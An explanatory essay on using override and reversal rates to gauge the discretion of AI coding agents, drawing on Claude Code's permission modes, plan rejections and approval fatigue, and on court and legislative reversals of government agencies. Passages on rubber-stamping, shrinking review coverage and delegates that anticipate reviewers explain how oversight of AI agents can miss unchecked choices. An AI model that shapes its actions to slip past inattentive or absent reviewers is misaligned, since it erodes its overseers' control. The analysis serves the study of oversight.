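# Override and reversal rates as a measure of AI agents' discretion

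## Discretion, overrides and the ways people check an AI agent

An override rate is the share of a party's decisions that someone with authority over it stops, changes or undoes. Political scientists have long used such rates as evidence about government agencies. If courts and legislatures seldom overturn an agency's decisions, the agency may have a lot of room to decide as it sees fit. People now leave a similar record when they work with AI agents, since they refuse some commands, cut some tasks short and throw some results away. It is not obvious whether that record shows how much room the AI agents have, and most of the terms for discussing the question come from the older work on government.

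### Delegation and discretion

To delegate is to let someone else act, and usually decide, on one's behalf. McCubbins, in *Abdication or Delegation?*, calls the person who wants a task performed the principal, and the person given the authority to perform it the agent. But "agent" now also means a kind of software. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the AI company Anthropic defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. "Delegate" is therefore a safer word for whoever acts for a principal, whether a government agency, an official or an AI agent. The principal is the person or body that the delegate acts for and that may overrule it.

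Principals delegate because they lack the time or expertise to do everything themselves. Open Casebook's *Who Controls Agency Discretion?*, a set of teaching materials on administrative law, points out that they would gain little if they had to confirm every detail. But a principal who never checks gives the delegate a chance to pursue its own goals instead of the principal's.

How much discretion a principal grants varies widely, even within one legislature. *Delegating Powers* (Epstein and O'Halloran, 1999) gives two American examples. The 1970 Clean Air Act required industries to use the "best available control technology" and left it to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to define "best". In 1973 Congress raised Social Security benefits by exactly 11 percent, which left the officials who paid them nothing to decide about the amount. A developer can give a coding agent a broad instruction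 like the Clean Air Act's, such as "Make the checkout page load faster", or an exact one like the benefit rise, such as "Change the timeout on line 40 from 30 seconds to 10".

Discretion is the room a delegate has to settle a matter by its own choice. The EPA had plenty of discretion over how to define "best". If the agency had picked a definition and a court had overturned it, the statute would have permitted the choice, but the agency would not have settled the matter. Realized discretion is the share of choices the delegate in fact settled, not the share it was permitted to settle. It is close to what economists call real authority, which is effective control over a decision rather than the formal right to make it.

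### Measuring before and after the delegate acts

Most political scientists who measure discretion read statutes. Epstein and O'Halloran took 257 important American laws enacted after the Second World War and computed the proportion of provisions in each that delegate policy-making authority to the executive. In the Tax Reform Act of 1969, 3 of the 136 major provisions delegated substantive authority, or about 2 percent. They also recorded constraints on that authority. Franchino (2023), in *Concepts and measures of bureaucratic constraints in European Union laws*, counts 14 categories of these constraints. Other researchers use the length of a law, assuming that more words mean more instructions. McCann, Shipan and Wang (2021), in *Measuring the Legislative Design of Judicial Review of Agency Actions*, compare each law's word count with the average for its policy area and use the inverse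 as a measure of discretion, though they concede that it is blunt. Vannoni, Ash and Morelli (2021), in *Measuring discretion and delegation in legislative texts*, automate the reading by using software to parse the grammar of each provision. Franchino finds hardly any consensus on which method is best.

All of these measures are ex ante, meaning that they infer discretion from rules and permissions before the delegate acts. AI agents also have such rules, and theirs are easier to read than a statute. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes the several modes in which its coding agent, Claude Code, can run. In Manual mode, the agent can read files without asking but must ask before most other actions. In acceptEdits mode, it can also change files in the working folder without asking. In auto mode, it can do nearly everything without asking, though a second AI model, the classifier,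 screens its actions and blocks some of them. Ranking sessions by mode would give only a rough measure of discretion, because users add rules of their own. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule allowing some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

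An ex post measure, such as the override rate, instead infers discretion from what happened to the delegate's choices after it made them. A measure and the control it describes can differ in type, which often causes confusion. Judicial review is an ex post control because courts act after the agency does. Yet when McCann and colleagues coded 420 laws for how far each one exposes agencies to judicial review, they produced an ex ante measure, because their index records what Congress allowed courts to do, not what the courts did.

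Why bother with the second kind of measure, when rules are public and outcomes are messy? One reason is that delegates leave a good deal of permitted latitude unused. Yackee and Yackee (2016), in *From Legislation to Regulation*, matched American statutes to the rules that agencies issued under them over a period of more than forty years. Agencies issued binding regulations in response to only about 40 percent of the authorizations. They were more likely to act when Congress made the regulation mandatory, but in a sizeable minority of cases they did nothing even then. A reader of the statute book alone would credit the agencies with a great deal of regulating that never took place. (Doing nothing can itself be a choice, of course, and one that leaves no rule for a court to strike down.)

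AI agents also leave some choices to their users. Anthropic found that on the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. When Claude sorted a sample of these stops by reason, the most common, at 35 percent, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. In many of those cases the agent presumably had permission to pick one and carry on. How often the agent asks also depends partly on the product's design and settings. Auto mode, for example, nudges it to keep working without such questions.

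The other reason is that principals leave formal control unused. McCubbins explains that Congress can undo almost any agency decision by passing a law, but the law must get through both chambers and survive a possible presidential veto, so an agency may be safe if it pleases just one chamber or the president. By contrast, *Defining Bureaucratic Autonomy*, a review of the comparative literature, finds that some democracies use stronger review afterwards in place of procedures beforehand. A measure built from procedures alone would make their agencies look freer than they are. Likewise, it would make an AI agent look freer than it is when a developer turns on acceptEdits but intends to read all the changes at the end.

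### Where a person can step in

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to add a password-reset page to an online shop. An override is any human act that stops, changes or undoes a choice the agent makes. The developer has at least six chances to override the agent during this task.

If the developer starts in plan mode, the agent reads the existing code, runs some commands to explore it and writes a plan, but doesn't change the shop's code until the developer approves. The developer can approve the plan and let the agent proceed in auto mode, approve it but check each edit, or send it back with comments. The developer can also open the plan in a text editor, rewrite part of it and then approve it, an override that a tally of yes and no answers would miss.

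Once work begins in Manual mode, the agent stops before most actions that change files, run shell commands or reach the network, and the developer allows or refuses each one. Some prompts also let the developer approve the command and switch to auto mode, which removes most later prompts. Since August 2026, new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans have started in auto mode by default, so many developers now see few prompts. When the classifier blocks a command, it reduces the agent's discretion without a human override. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

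The developer can also interrupt the agent while it is working. Anthropic treats this as a separate method of supervision from approving actions. Unlike approval, it requires the developer to watch the agent work. People sometimes interrupt because the agent is slow or because they already have what they need, not because they disagree with it.

When the agent finishes, the developer can read the changes line by line and edit them, keeping the page but rewriting the part that sends the email. The next step is to merge the changes into the code the whole team shares. On most teams, the changes are first submitted as a pull request, a proposal that other people can inspect, and a colleague may refuse it. The colleague is a second principal, who may never have seen the plan or the prompts. In auto mode, the classifier by default blocks the agent from merging a pull request that no human has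 approved and from approving its own pull requests.

Last, somebody can roll the work back. This is a reversal, an override that comes after the choice has taken effect, as when a court vacates a rule. Claude Code saves a checkpoint before each of the user's messages, and a rewind command restores the files to an earlier one. According to Anthropic's documentation, the command does not undo changes that shell commands made to files, or most edits by subagents, which are helper agents that the main one launches. To undo those, or anything already in the shared code, the developer needs a version-control system such as Git. A team's reversals may therefore be recorded in two places, and some actions, such as sending an email to a customer, cannot be undone.

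### The fraction and its denominator

The override rate is a fraction:

override rate = overrides ÷ choices in a stated set that the principal could have overridden

People tend to quote an override rate without giving its denominator. Suppose the agent took 200 actions on the password-reset page, 40 of them produced a prompt, and the developer refused 2. The override rate is 5 percent of prompts or 1 percent of actions. If the developer had written a rule beforehand that let 30 of the harmless commands through without asking, the same 2 refusals would come from only 10 prompts, and the rate per prompt would be 20 percent, even though the developer's judgment of every command was the same. The rate rises because coverage, the share of the agent's actions that a human is asked to review, falls from 20 percent to 5 percent.

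Each opportunity to step in has its own natural denominator, and its own blind spot.

| Override | Natural denominator | What the fraction misses |
|---|---|---|
| Sending back a plan | Plans presented | Tasks that began without a plan |
| Refusing a prompt | Prompts shown | Actions that a mode, rule or classifier let through |
| Interrupting | Turns, the stretches of work between a user's messages | Whether anyone was watching |
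| Editing the result | Changes delivered | Faults the person did not notice |
| Refusing to merge | Pull requests submitted | Work the user dropped earlier |
| Rolling back | Changes that took effect | Changes nobody could undo |

Anthropic reports that users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39 percent of its plans. Someone could cite the first figure to argue that the agent is hardly supervised, or the second to argue that it is closely supervised. A quarter of interactive sessions also start in a mode that bypasses the prompts, so they contribute almost nothing to the 97 percent figure.

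Government figures have the same weakness. In 1988 Congress set up a commission to choose military bases to close. The commission's list would take effect unless Congress passed a resolution against it, and members could not amend the list. The commission named 86 bases for closure and 54 for realignment, and the House overwhelmingly defeated the motion to disapprove. This could be counted as no overrides in 140 decisions about bases, or as no overrides in one decision about a list. The second count seems fairer, since a member who objected to a single base could only oppose it by rejecting the whole list.

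The denominator of a reversal rate can also shrink because principals cannot review the agent's choices. McCann and colleagues compared their index of agencies' exposure to judicial review with a random sample of federal appeals court cases. Agencies in years when their exposure was above the median were respondents in about 38 cases over three years, compared with about 8 for the rest. An agency that Congress has shielded from the courts will have few reversals, even if its decisions are bad.

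### Three readings of a low rate

Even with an honest denominator, a low override rate has at least three explanations, and they have very different implications for discretion.

A low override rate may reflect tight control. Nobody overturned the officials who added 11 percent to Social Security payments, because they could only make arithmetic errors. People will also rarely refuse the requests of an AI agent that can only read files. Control can be tight even when the rules don't show it, since a delegate that expects an override may avoid the choice that would prompt it. Calvert, McCubbins and Weingast (1989) model an extreme case in *A Theory of Political Control and Agency Discretion*. In the simplest version of their model, bureaucrats are the only people actively making policy, yet the policy is traceable entirely to what elected officials want. The paper therefore distinguishes authority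 from discretion. An observer who counted overrides would find none and might wrongly conclude that the bureaucrats were free of control.

Real agreement also produces a low override rate, when the delegate has discretion and uses it as the principal would have wished. Epstein and O'Halloran give airline safety as a case where legislators and officials want nearly the same thing, fewer accidents at a cost the airlines can bear. The useful quantity is congruence, the probability that the delegate makes the choice an informed principal would have made. Where congruence is high, a principal can grant wide discretion and seldom regret it. The definition requires an informed principal because one who has not looked at a choice can hardly be said to agree with it.

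The remaining possibility is inattention, or rubber-stamping, which means approving a choice without the examination that would have revealed a reason to refuse it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving. The reasons people delegate also give a reason to expect rubber-stamping. Epstein and O'Halloran argue that legislators who delegate because they lack time and expertise will still lack both when they have to oversee the result. The same must often be true of someone who gives a coding agent a job they could not have done themselves. When the principal is inattentive, the delegate settles almost everything, so its realized discretion is very wide even though no principal decided that it should be. The approval log looks the same as it would if the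 user had read every command and agreed.

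## What court reversals and legislative vetoes have been taken to show

Court rulings on US federal agencies' decisions are one of the longest records of overrides that anyone has studied. People who lose by an agency's rule or its decision in a dispute can often ask a court to set it aside, and scholars count how often the agency wins. *Tired of Winning* (Davis Noll, 2021) reviews several decades of these counts, in which agencies won about 70 percent of the time. According to Davis Noll, people have inferred that success in court tends to support the theory that presidents have a lot of discretion to make policy through their agencies.

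Many of the studies revolve around a single case. In *Chevron* (1984), the Supreme Court told judges to review an agency's reading of a statute in two steps. If the statute is clear, the judge applies it. If it is silent or ambiguous, the judge must accept any reasonable reading the agency offers, even one the judge would not have chosen. On paper this widened agencies' discretion at a known date, so if win rates track discretion, they should have risen afterwards. (The Court overturned *Chevron* in 2024, in *Loper Bright*. Judges must now reach their own view of what a statute means, though they may still give the agency's view some respect.)

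### Win rates under Chevron

In an early and influential study, Schuck and Elliott (1990) coded roughly 2,500 appeals-court decisions by hand, recording whether the court affirmed the agency's action or sent it back, and seemed to find the expected rise in affirmances after the 1984 *Chevron* ruling. Stiglitz (2026), in *Deference Realities*, gives their affirmance rates as 55 percent in 1965, 61 percent in 1975, 76 percent in 1984, 81 percent in 1985 and 76 percent in 1988. The 1985 increase is weak evidence that the ruling had an effect, because the rate had already climbed 15 points between 1975 and 1984, and by 1988 it had fallen back to its 1984 level. The study also sampled only a few months of each year and covered every kind of agency decision, whereas *Chevron* concerns only readings of statutes.

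Barnett and Walker (2017), in *Chevron in the Circuit Courts*, examined only agencies' interpretations of statutes. They found 1,558 in published appeals-court decisions from 2003 through 2013 that referred to *Chevron*. The courts upheld 71 percent of them. Agencies won 77.4 percent of the time when the court applied *Chevron* deference and 53.6 percent when it did not.

The cases without deference included some decided under the *Skidmore* standard, where a court gives the agency's view some weight depending on how thorough and consistent it is, and some under de novo review, where the court decides the question afresh. Barnett and Walker compared their figures with Eskridge and Baer's for the Supreme Court from 1984 to 2006.

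| Standard of review | Agency win rate, appeals courts | Agency win rate, Supreme Court |
|---|---|---|
| *Chevron* deference | 77.4% | 76.2% |
| *Skidmore* | 56.0% | 73.5% |
| De novo | 38.5% | 66.0% |

Barnett and Walker suggest that the choice of standard matters in the appeals courts and may not matter much in the Supreme Court.

Their figures for the two steps are more informative than the overall gap. When appeals courts applied *Chevron*, they stopped at the first step 30 percent of the time, holding that the statute was clear, and agencies won only 39 percent of those cases, almost exactly agencies' success rate under de novo review. In the 70 percent of cases that reached the second step, agencies won 93.8 percent. An agency's latitude under *Chevron* therefore seems to have depended heavily on whether a judge found the statute ambiguous, and judges can disagree about that.

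Judges also had some choice about whether to invoke *Chevron*, which makes the 25-point gap hard to interpret. In an extreme example from Stiglitz, judges cite *Chevron* only when they have already decided to uphold the agency. Agencies would then win every *Chevron* case, even though the doctrine had no effect. There is a hint of this in Barnett and Walker's data. The appeals court for the D.C. Circuit applied *Chevron* 88.6 percent of the time, while the Sixth Circuit applied it only 60.7 percent of the time. Yet when the Sixth Circuit did apply it, agencies won 88.2 percent of the time, the highest rate in the country. Its judges may have saved the doctrine for agencies they meant to uphold anyway, or they may have used it less often and taken it more seriously when they did.

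### The politics of the reviewer

An agency's win rate also depends on which judges hear the case. Miles and Sunstein (2006), in *Do Judges Make Regulatory Policy?*, examined 84 Supreme Court decisions from 1989 to 2005, and 253 appeals-court opinions from 1990 to 2004 that involved the EPA or the National Labor Relations Board. They coded each agency decision as liberal or conservative by a method they admit is crude, counting a decision as liberal, for example, if an industry group had challenged it.

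On the Supreme Court, the most conservative justices were 30 percentage points more likely to uphold a conservative agency interpretation than a liberal one. The more liberal justices were 27 points more likely to uphold a liberal interpretation than a conservative one. Justice Scalia was the least deferential justice although he was *Chevron*'s most vocal enthusiast on the Court, and Justice Breyer was the most deferential although he was its most vocal critic there.

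Appeals court judges split in a similar way. Judges appointed by Democratic presidents were about 14 points more likely than Republican appointees to uphold a liberal agency decision, and 19 points less likely to uphold a conservative one. The difference was larger on panels of three Republican appointees, where a judge was over 40 points more likely to uphold a conservative decision than a liberal one. Miles and Sunstein warn against relying on the exact size of these panel effects because the number of cases is small.

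Suppose the EPA adopts the same reading of a statute twice, and two differently composed panels review it. The agency has the same permitted discretion each time, but its chance of reversal could differ by tens of percentage points. So a win rate partly measures how closely the agency agrees with the judges it happens to draw. Averaging over many judges helps only while the mix of judges and the politics of the agencies stay roughly constant.

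### When agencies lose most of their cases

Both the agencies' aims and their results changed sharply under the first Trump administration. Davis Noll tracked challenges to its agencies' actions until January 20, 2021, and found 278 that had reached some resolution. The agencies had won 65 of these, or 23 percent.

The agencies did badly in every area. They won 10 percent of immigration cases and 24 percent of cases on the environment, energy and natural resources, which made up half of the total. Six percent of the rules that merely delayed an earlier rule survived. Some observers blamed haste and inexperience in the first months, but the overall win rate reached only 25 percent in the spring of 2019 and then fell. Others blamed liberal judges. The agencies did better before judges appointed by Republican presidents, but still much worse than the historical norm.

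The 23 percent and 70 percent figures are not quite comparable. Davis Noll left out independent agencies and routine suits, such as individual immigration decisions, because the study was about policymaking. Barnett and Walker's sample included immigration adjudications. Davis Noll also counted a loss when an agency withdrew its action after being sued, which earlier studies could not do because they worked from databases of judicial decisions. Excluding these withdrawals raises the win rate only to 26 percent. Nobody has shown what the older figure would be for a similar set of contested policies, but the choice of cases seems unlikely to explain the whole difference.

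These agencies' higher loss rate does not necessarily mean that they had less discretion than their predecessors. They worked largely under the same statutes and doctrines, so an ex ante measure would have shown little change. The agencies differed from their predecessors in what they tried to do and how carefully they did it. The largest group of losses involved actions that courts found to be outside the agency's statutory authority. Other agencies skipped the public comment period, or repealed a rule without addressing the benefits that the government had earlier said it would bring.

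Davis Noll concludes that judicial review is a stronger check on presidents than people had thought. That seems right as a claim about realized discretion, since the agencies failed to settle most of these matters as they wanted. Their losses are much weaker evidence of how much discretion the law gave them, because a more careful administration might have used that discretion with far fewer losses.

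### A century and a half of cases

Each of these studies covers only a few years, a few agencies or the cases that cite a particular doctrine. Stiglitz tried to avoid these limits by using language models to read nearly every decision. He started with about 465,000 published appeals-court decisions and 26,000 Supreme Court decisions from 1875 to 2020, about 1.4 billion words in total.

Stiglitz first trained a small language model to find cases in which a court reviewed an agency's reading of a statute, using cases that the legal database Westlaw had already labeled. The model found about 28,000 such cases. It correctly classified 93 percent of the cases held back from training.

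Deciding who had won was harder, because judges discuss both sides at length and may not give the answer until deep in the opinion. Four law students read hundreds of cases and marked whether the court had accepted or rejected the agency's interpretation. Stiglitz first asked a large language model for the outcome, but it did poorly. A two-stage method worked better. A large model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, summarized how the court had treated the agency's interpretation, and a smaller model, trained on the students' answers, classified the summary. This matched the students' coding 84 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for random guesses. Most mistakes seem to have come from the summaries, which sometimes failed to distinguish siding with the agency from siding with the lower court.

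Over the past hundred years, agencies won 58 percent of these cases in the appeals courts and 50 percent in the Supreme Court. Stiglitz then compared three periods. Before 1937, judges mostly decided for themselves what a statute meant. From then until 1984, they deferred to agencies some of the time. After 1984, they applied *Chevron*. Formal deference grew at each step, yet the agencies' win rate stayed at about 60 percent in the appeals courts and fell from about 60 percent to 50 percent in the Supreme Court.

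Averages over long periods can hide a great deal, so Stiglitz also compared the years just before and just after each change, using windows of five to forty years. Some versions compared each judge only with his or her own earlier decisions, to rule out the effect of new appointments. In the five-year version that adjusts for both judge and agency, *Chevron* raised agencies' win rate in the appeals courts by 0.4 of a percentage point. Moving a case from one randomly chosen circuit to another would have changed the agency's chances by about 5 points on average, and all but one of the appeals-court estimates for *Chevron* were reliably smaller than that. Individual agencies showed no common pattern either, since for every one that did better after 1984, another did worse. The Supreme Court results are less certain, partly because the justices choose which cases to hear.

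Courts twice announced that agencies would have more room, and both times the reversal rate barely moved. The doctrines may never have given agencies more room in practice, in which case the win rate was accurate and the written rules were misleading. Or agencies may have gained room and used it to attempt bolder readings of the law, which kept their win rate down. Stiglitz's formal model suggests that bolder readings would hide only part of the doctrines' effect, but he accepts that he cannot rule this explanation out. Either way, the win rate alone would not have shown how much discretion the agencies had.

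Stiglitz's result does not flatly contradict Barnett and Walker's 25-point gap. Barnett and Walker compared cases in which judges invoked deference with cases from the same years in which judges did not, while Stiglitz compared all cases before the ruling with all cases after it. His comparison is the better test of whether the doctrine changed outcomes, because it does not depend on whether judges chose to invoke deference.

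### Judges with too little time

If doctrine does not explain why agencies usually win, the reason may be that judges are short of time and expertise, as Stiglitz suggests. A federal judge is a generalist with one to four law clerks, mostly recent graduates. The agency has a detailed record, competent lawyers and the backing of an elected administration. Whatever the official standard of review, siding with the agency takes less work than writing a defensible opinion against it. Judges therefore let most cases go the agency's way and spend their effort on the few they care about. *Chevron* itself may be an example. Justice Blackmun wrote "Whew!" on the first page of the draft opinion, and one historian of the case thinks he may have been relieved that he didn't have to engage with it any further.

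If Stiglitz is right, a fair part of the agencies' success is closer to rubber-stamping than to agreement, because judges uphold some decisions they would have rejected if they had had time to examine them.

He has not tested the idea but proposes two ways to do so. In 1930 Congress gave each appeals judge a law clerk for the first time, and in 1978 it increased the number of appeals judgeships by about 35 percent. If overwork makes judges defer, agencies should have started losing more often after each change, especially before judges who disagreed with them politically. The idea also makes the effect of *Loper Bright* harder to measure. The appeals courts' caseload fell from about 50,000 in 2020 to about 40,000 in 2024, so agencies might start to lose more often simply because judges have more time.

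### Agencies that few people can sue

Congress has a good deal of control over which agency decisions can reach a court. To build their index of exposure to judicial review, McCann and colleagues recorded whether each of the 420 laws they studied allows, limits or forbids review, how soon a challenger must sue, which court hears the case, what standard it applies and who may bring the case. They then used a statistical model to combine these features into one score, with higher scores meaning more exposure.

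McCann and colleagues found 55 laws that forbid review of at least some agency actions, although legal scholars had generally thought that Congress almost never does this. Of the 420 laws, 268 don't mention review, which leaves in place a general presumption that courts may review what agencies do. Exposure to review can vary within a single law. The 2010 Dodd-Frank financial reform act left the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau highly exposed to the courts (a score of 1.61) and shielded the Securities and Exchange Commission (−1.37).

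Laws that left agencies less discretion also scored 0.126 higher for exposure than laws that left them more, or about 4 percent of the index's range. The difference is small, and the estimate uses a law's length as a proxy for discretion. If the difference is real, the agencies that are easiest to sue tend to have the least discretion, and a win rate pooled across the whole government would underrepresent the agencies with the most.

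### Vetoes that follow elections

Congress can also overturn agencies' rules directly. It used to write laws that let one or both chambers cancel an agency's decision without the president's approval, but the Supreme Court struck down this "legislative veto" in 1983. The nearest substitute is the Congressional Review Act of 1996, which lets Congress pass a resolution disapproving a new rule. A minority in the Senate cannot filibuster the resolution, but the president must sign it or Congress must override a veto. The agency may not then issue a substantially similar rule unless a new law allows it.

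By December 2025, Congress had used the act to overturn 42 rules. Stiglitz puts the number of rules agencies issue at around 4,000 a year, many of them minor, which would make about 120,000 since the act passed. Congress has therefore overturned roughly one in 3,000. Agencies issue about 75 major rules a year, and even if all 42 overturned rules were major, Congress would have overturned less than 2 percent of major rules.

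The timing matters more than the rate.

| Years | Rules overturned | Change of president |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1 | Clinton to Bush |
| 2017–2018 | 16 | Obama to Trump |
| 2021 | 3 | Trump to Biden |
| 2025 | 22 | Biden to Trump |

In every other year the number was zero, because a president will rarely sign a disapproval of a rule that his own appointees have just written. President Obama vetoed all five that reached him. But the act lets a new Congress take up rules that agencies finished in roughly the last 60 working days of the old one, so a party that wins the presidency and both chambers from the other can cancel those of its predecessor's last rules that it dislikes. The nearest thing to an exception came in 2017, when Congress overturned a rule on arbitration that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had issued under President Trump, but the bureau's director was still an Obama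 appointee.

Congress overturned 22 agency rules in 2025 and none in 2024, but these counts don't measure how often agencies overreached. The overturned rules were mostly ones that the previous administration had wanted. The agencies' choices had matched what their old principal wanted, and then the principal changed. Similarly, if a new manager took over a software project and threw out features that the old manager had asked for, an AI agent's reversal rate would rise sharply without any change in how the agent behaved or what it was allowed to do.

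### Committees that nearly always say yes

In the European Union, the principals vote on many measures before they take effect. EU laws often leave the details to the European Commission, the Union's executive, which must submit many of its draft measures to a committee of officials from the member states. Under the stricter of the two main procedures, the Commission adopts the measure if a qualified majority (at least 55 percent of member states, with at least 65 percent of the population) votes in favor, and the draft is blocked if a qualified majority votes against. If neither side has enough votes, the committee gives no opinion and the Commission can often adopt the measure anyway, though in sensitive areas such as health it must first take the draft to an appeal committee.

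The committees approve the great majority of drafts and very rarely give negative opinions. People disagree about what this means. One view is that the member states closely control the Commission, because national officials see drafts early and ask for changes, and the Commission calls a vote only when it expects to win. Another is that the committees mostly defer, because the measures are technical and the Commission knows more about them than the national officials do. A third, more optimistic view is that the officials and the Commission's staff are specialists in the same field who discuss a problem until they agree.

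The votes can't settle this, because nearly every vote would be a yes under all three accounts. A better test would compare the Commission's first drafts with the versions the committees approve. Heavy rewriting at the members' request would be evidence of control, and would amount to many overrides missing from the voting record. If the drafts hardly changed, deference or early agreement would be more likely.

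A tally of yes and no votes also does not show when the principals failed to reach a decision. In 2023 the member states voted twice in committee on whether to renew the EU's approval of the weedkiller glyphosate, and neither side reached a qualified majority either time. The Commission, which the member states had neither supported nor overridden, then renewed the approval for ten years.

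## How anticipation and selective challenge distort reversal rates

The European Commission may win nearly every committee vote because it rewrites its drafts until it expects to win. Other delegates can also avoid overrides by adjusting their decisions to what they expect reviewers to accept. A reversal rate also depends on who complains, since courts can only reverse decisions that somebody challenges. Anticipation and selective challenge both occur before review, and either can change a reversal rate while the delegate's discretion stays the same.

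### The club behind the door

By the early 1980s, many observers thought that Congress had lost control of American regulatory agencies. They noted that congressional committees rarely held hearings on the agencies, paid little attention to their budgets and appointments, and often knew little about what the agencies did. *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* (Weingast and Moran, 1982) argued that these facts fit just as well with the theory that Congress did control the agencies.

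Weingast and Moran argue that congressional committees reward agencies that serve their members' interests with larger budgets, influence who runs them, and have staff monitor them informally. Committees save public hearings and investigations for agencies that stray too far from those interests. An agency that knows this will usually comply, so Congress will seldom have to punish it. Weingast and Moran call the threat a "club behind the door", which is used less often the more effective it is. An agency would therefore have few sanctions on record whether it obeyed Congress or Congress ignored it.

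They tried to tell the two apart by studying the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection laws. At the time, the FTC was the most notorious example of an agency supposedly out of control. It had tried to curb television advertising aimed at children, sued the largest oil and cereal companies, and investigated undertakers and used-car dealers. In 1979 senators attacked it at public hearings, and over the next two years Congress halted the children's advertising rule and restricted the agency's powers.

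Weingast and Moran compared what the FTC's overseers wanted with what the agency did. They measured what senators wanted by the ratings that Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal pressure group, gives to members of Congress. These ratings alone predicted 82 percent of individual senators' votes on FTC issues. Weingast and Moran measured what the agency did by the mix of cases it brought from 1964 to 1976. When the Senate subcommittee that oversaw the FTC had higher ratings, the agency brought more of its cases under the Truth in Lending Act, a newer consumer law, and fewer under older laws on textile labeling and the protection of small businesses. It is hard to see why the caseload would follow the subcommittee's politics if Congress had been ignoring the agency.

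The sanctions in the 1979 clash seem to have come from new overseers undoing their predecessors' policies, much as Congress cancels the last rules of a departing administration. After the 1976 election the subcommittee shrank from fourteen members to six, only two of whom had served on it the year before. Its average ADA rating fell from 57 in 1977 to 26 in 1979, while the whole Senate's fell only from 46 to 38. The FTC still had many proceedings under way that the old subcommittee had encouraged, and as late as 1977 Congress was criticizing it for moving too slowly.

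This is decent evidence against neglect, at least for one agency, but weaker evidence of obedience. The subcommittee and the FTC may both have been responding to the same consumer movement, or the agency may have agreed with its overseers. Michael Pertschuk, who became FTC chairman in 1977, had been chief of staff of the Senate Commerce Committee and had written much of the legislation that the agency enforced, so he hardly needed the threat of sanctions to share the old subcommittee's views.

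A developer could test for anticipation by giving an AI agent the same task under two different sets of stated preferences and measuring how much its choices change. This test is useful because it doesn't rely on overrides. If the choices hardly change, anticipation is unlikely to explain a low override rate.

### How a delegate spends extra latitude

Stiglitz uses a simple model to work out how much anticipation can hide. An agency chooses how boldly to read a statute. Call the boldness x, on a scale from 0 to 1. It then draws a judge at random. Each judge has a tolerance on the same scale and strikes down any reading that exceeds it. If judges' tolerances are uniform between 0 and 1, a reading of boldness x survives with probability 1 − x. The agency prefers bold readings, so it gains x if its reading survives and nothing if it doesn't. It therefore chooses x to maximize

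x × (1 − x)

This is greatest at x = 0.5. Half of the judges have a tolerance below 0.5, so the agency loses half of its cases.

Now suppose that courts begin to defer, and each judge accepts readings up to d bolder than before, where d is the extra discretion the courts have given the agency. Let d be 0.2. If the agency kept x at 0.5, only judges with a tolerance below 0.3 would strike its reading down, and its reversal rate would fall from 50 to 30 percent.

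But the agency can now do better with a bolder reading. A reading survives with probability 1.2 − x, so the agency's expected gain is x × (1.2 − x), which is greatest at x = 0.6. Judges with a tolerance below 0.4 strike that reading down, so the reversal rate falls only to 40 percent. The agency uses half of its extra latitude to be bolder and half to reduce its risk of reversal. Its expected gain rises by 44 percent, from 0.25 to 0.36, a much larger change than the one in its reversal rate.

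An agency that values boldness more uses even less of the deference it gets to lower its risk of reversal. Stiglitz gives the example of an EPA that thinks half measures can't solve climate change. Such an agency's gain could be represented as x³ instead of x, so that a reading of boldness 0.5 is worth only 0.125. Without deference it maximizes x³ × (1 − x), which gives x = 0.75 and a reversal rate of 75 percent. When d is 0.2, it chooses x = 0.9 and is still reversed 70 percent of the time.

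| Agency's gain | Deference (d) | Boldness chosen | Reversal rate | Reversal rate if it had not adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 0.50 | 50% | – |
| x | 0.2 | 0.60 | 40% | 30% |
| x³ | 0 | 0.75 | 75% | – |
| x³ | 0.2 | 0.90 | 70% | 55% |

In this example, each agency's reversal rate always moves in the right direction as its discretion changes, so a researcher can learn something by following one agency over time. Comparing agencies is riskier, because the bold agency loses 70 percent of its cases even when courts defer to it, while the milder agency loses only 50 percent when they don't. In that case, ranking the two by reversal rate would wrongly suggest that the milder agency has more discretion.

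In this model, an agency that loses a case gives up only the policy. If losing also brings the kind of punishment that Weingast and Moran describe, the agency becomes more timid. Suppose the gain is x again, courts do not defer, and each reversal reduces the agency's payoff by a further 0.8. The agency then does best by attempting very little, at x = 0.1, and its reversal rate is 10 percent. An agency that faces no punishment but enjoys deference of 0.8 would choose x = 0.9 and have the same reversal rate, even though it gets nearly everything it could want.

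Stiglitz doubts that anticipation explains why agencies' win rates stayed flat after *Chevron*. His estimates of the decision's effect are small even for the first few years, when agencies had little time to become bolder. Some are negative, which anticipation alone would not produce. Technocratic agencies, which should have used more of their new latitude to win more often rather than to act more boldly, also did not obviously gain more than mission-driven agencies. These reasons are sensible but not conclusive, because nobody can directly observe agencies' boldness or judges' tolerance.

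### Training on acceptance

An AI system can learn to anticipate its reviewers when its developer trains it on how people have responded to it, or when it adapts to refusals within a session.

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has done the first with its autocomplete system, Tab. Tab has less freedom than an AI agent, since it only proposes edits, but the way it learned from rejections is unusually clear. As a programmer types, Tab may show a suggested edit, and the programmer accepts it by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explained in 2025 how Cursor trained the system on these responses. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that it earns more of a numerical reward. In the simplified version they give, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the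 programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, the average reward for showing it is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore gets the most reward on average by showing a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 percent. Cursor released each new version to users, collected their responses and trained again, with each cycle taking about two hours. Jackson and colleagues note that most other companies train on fixed datasets or pay people to label examples.

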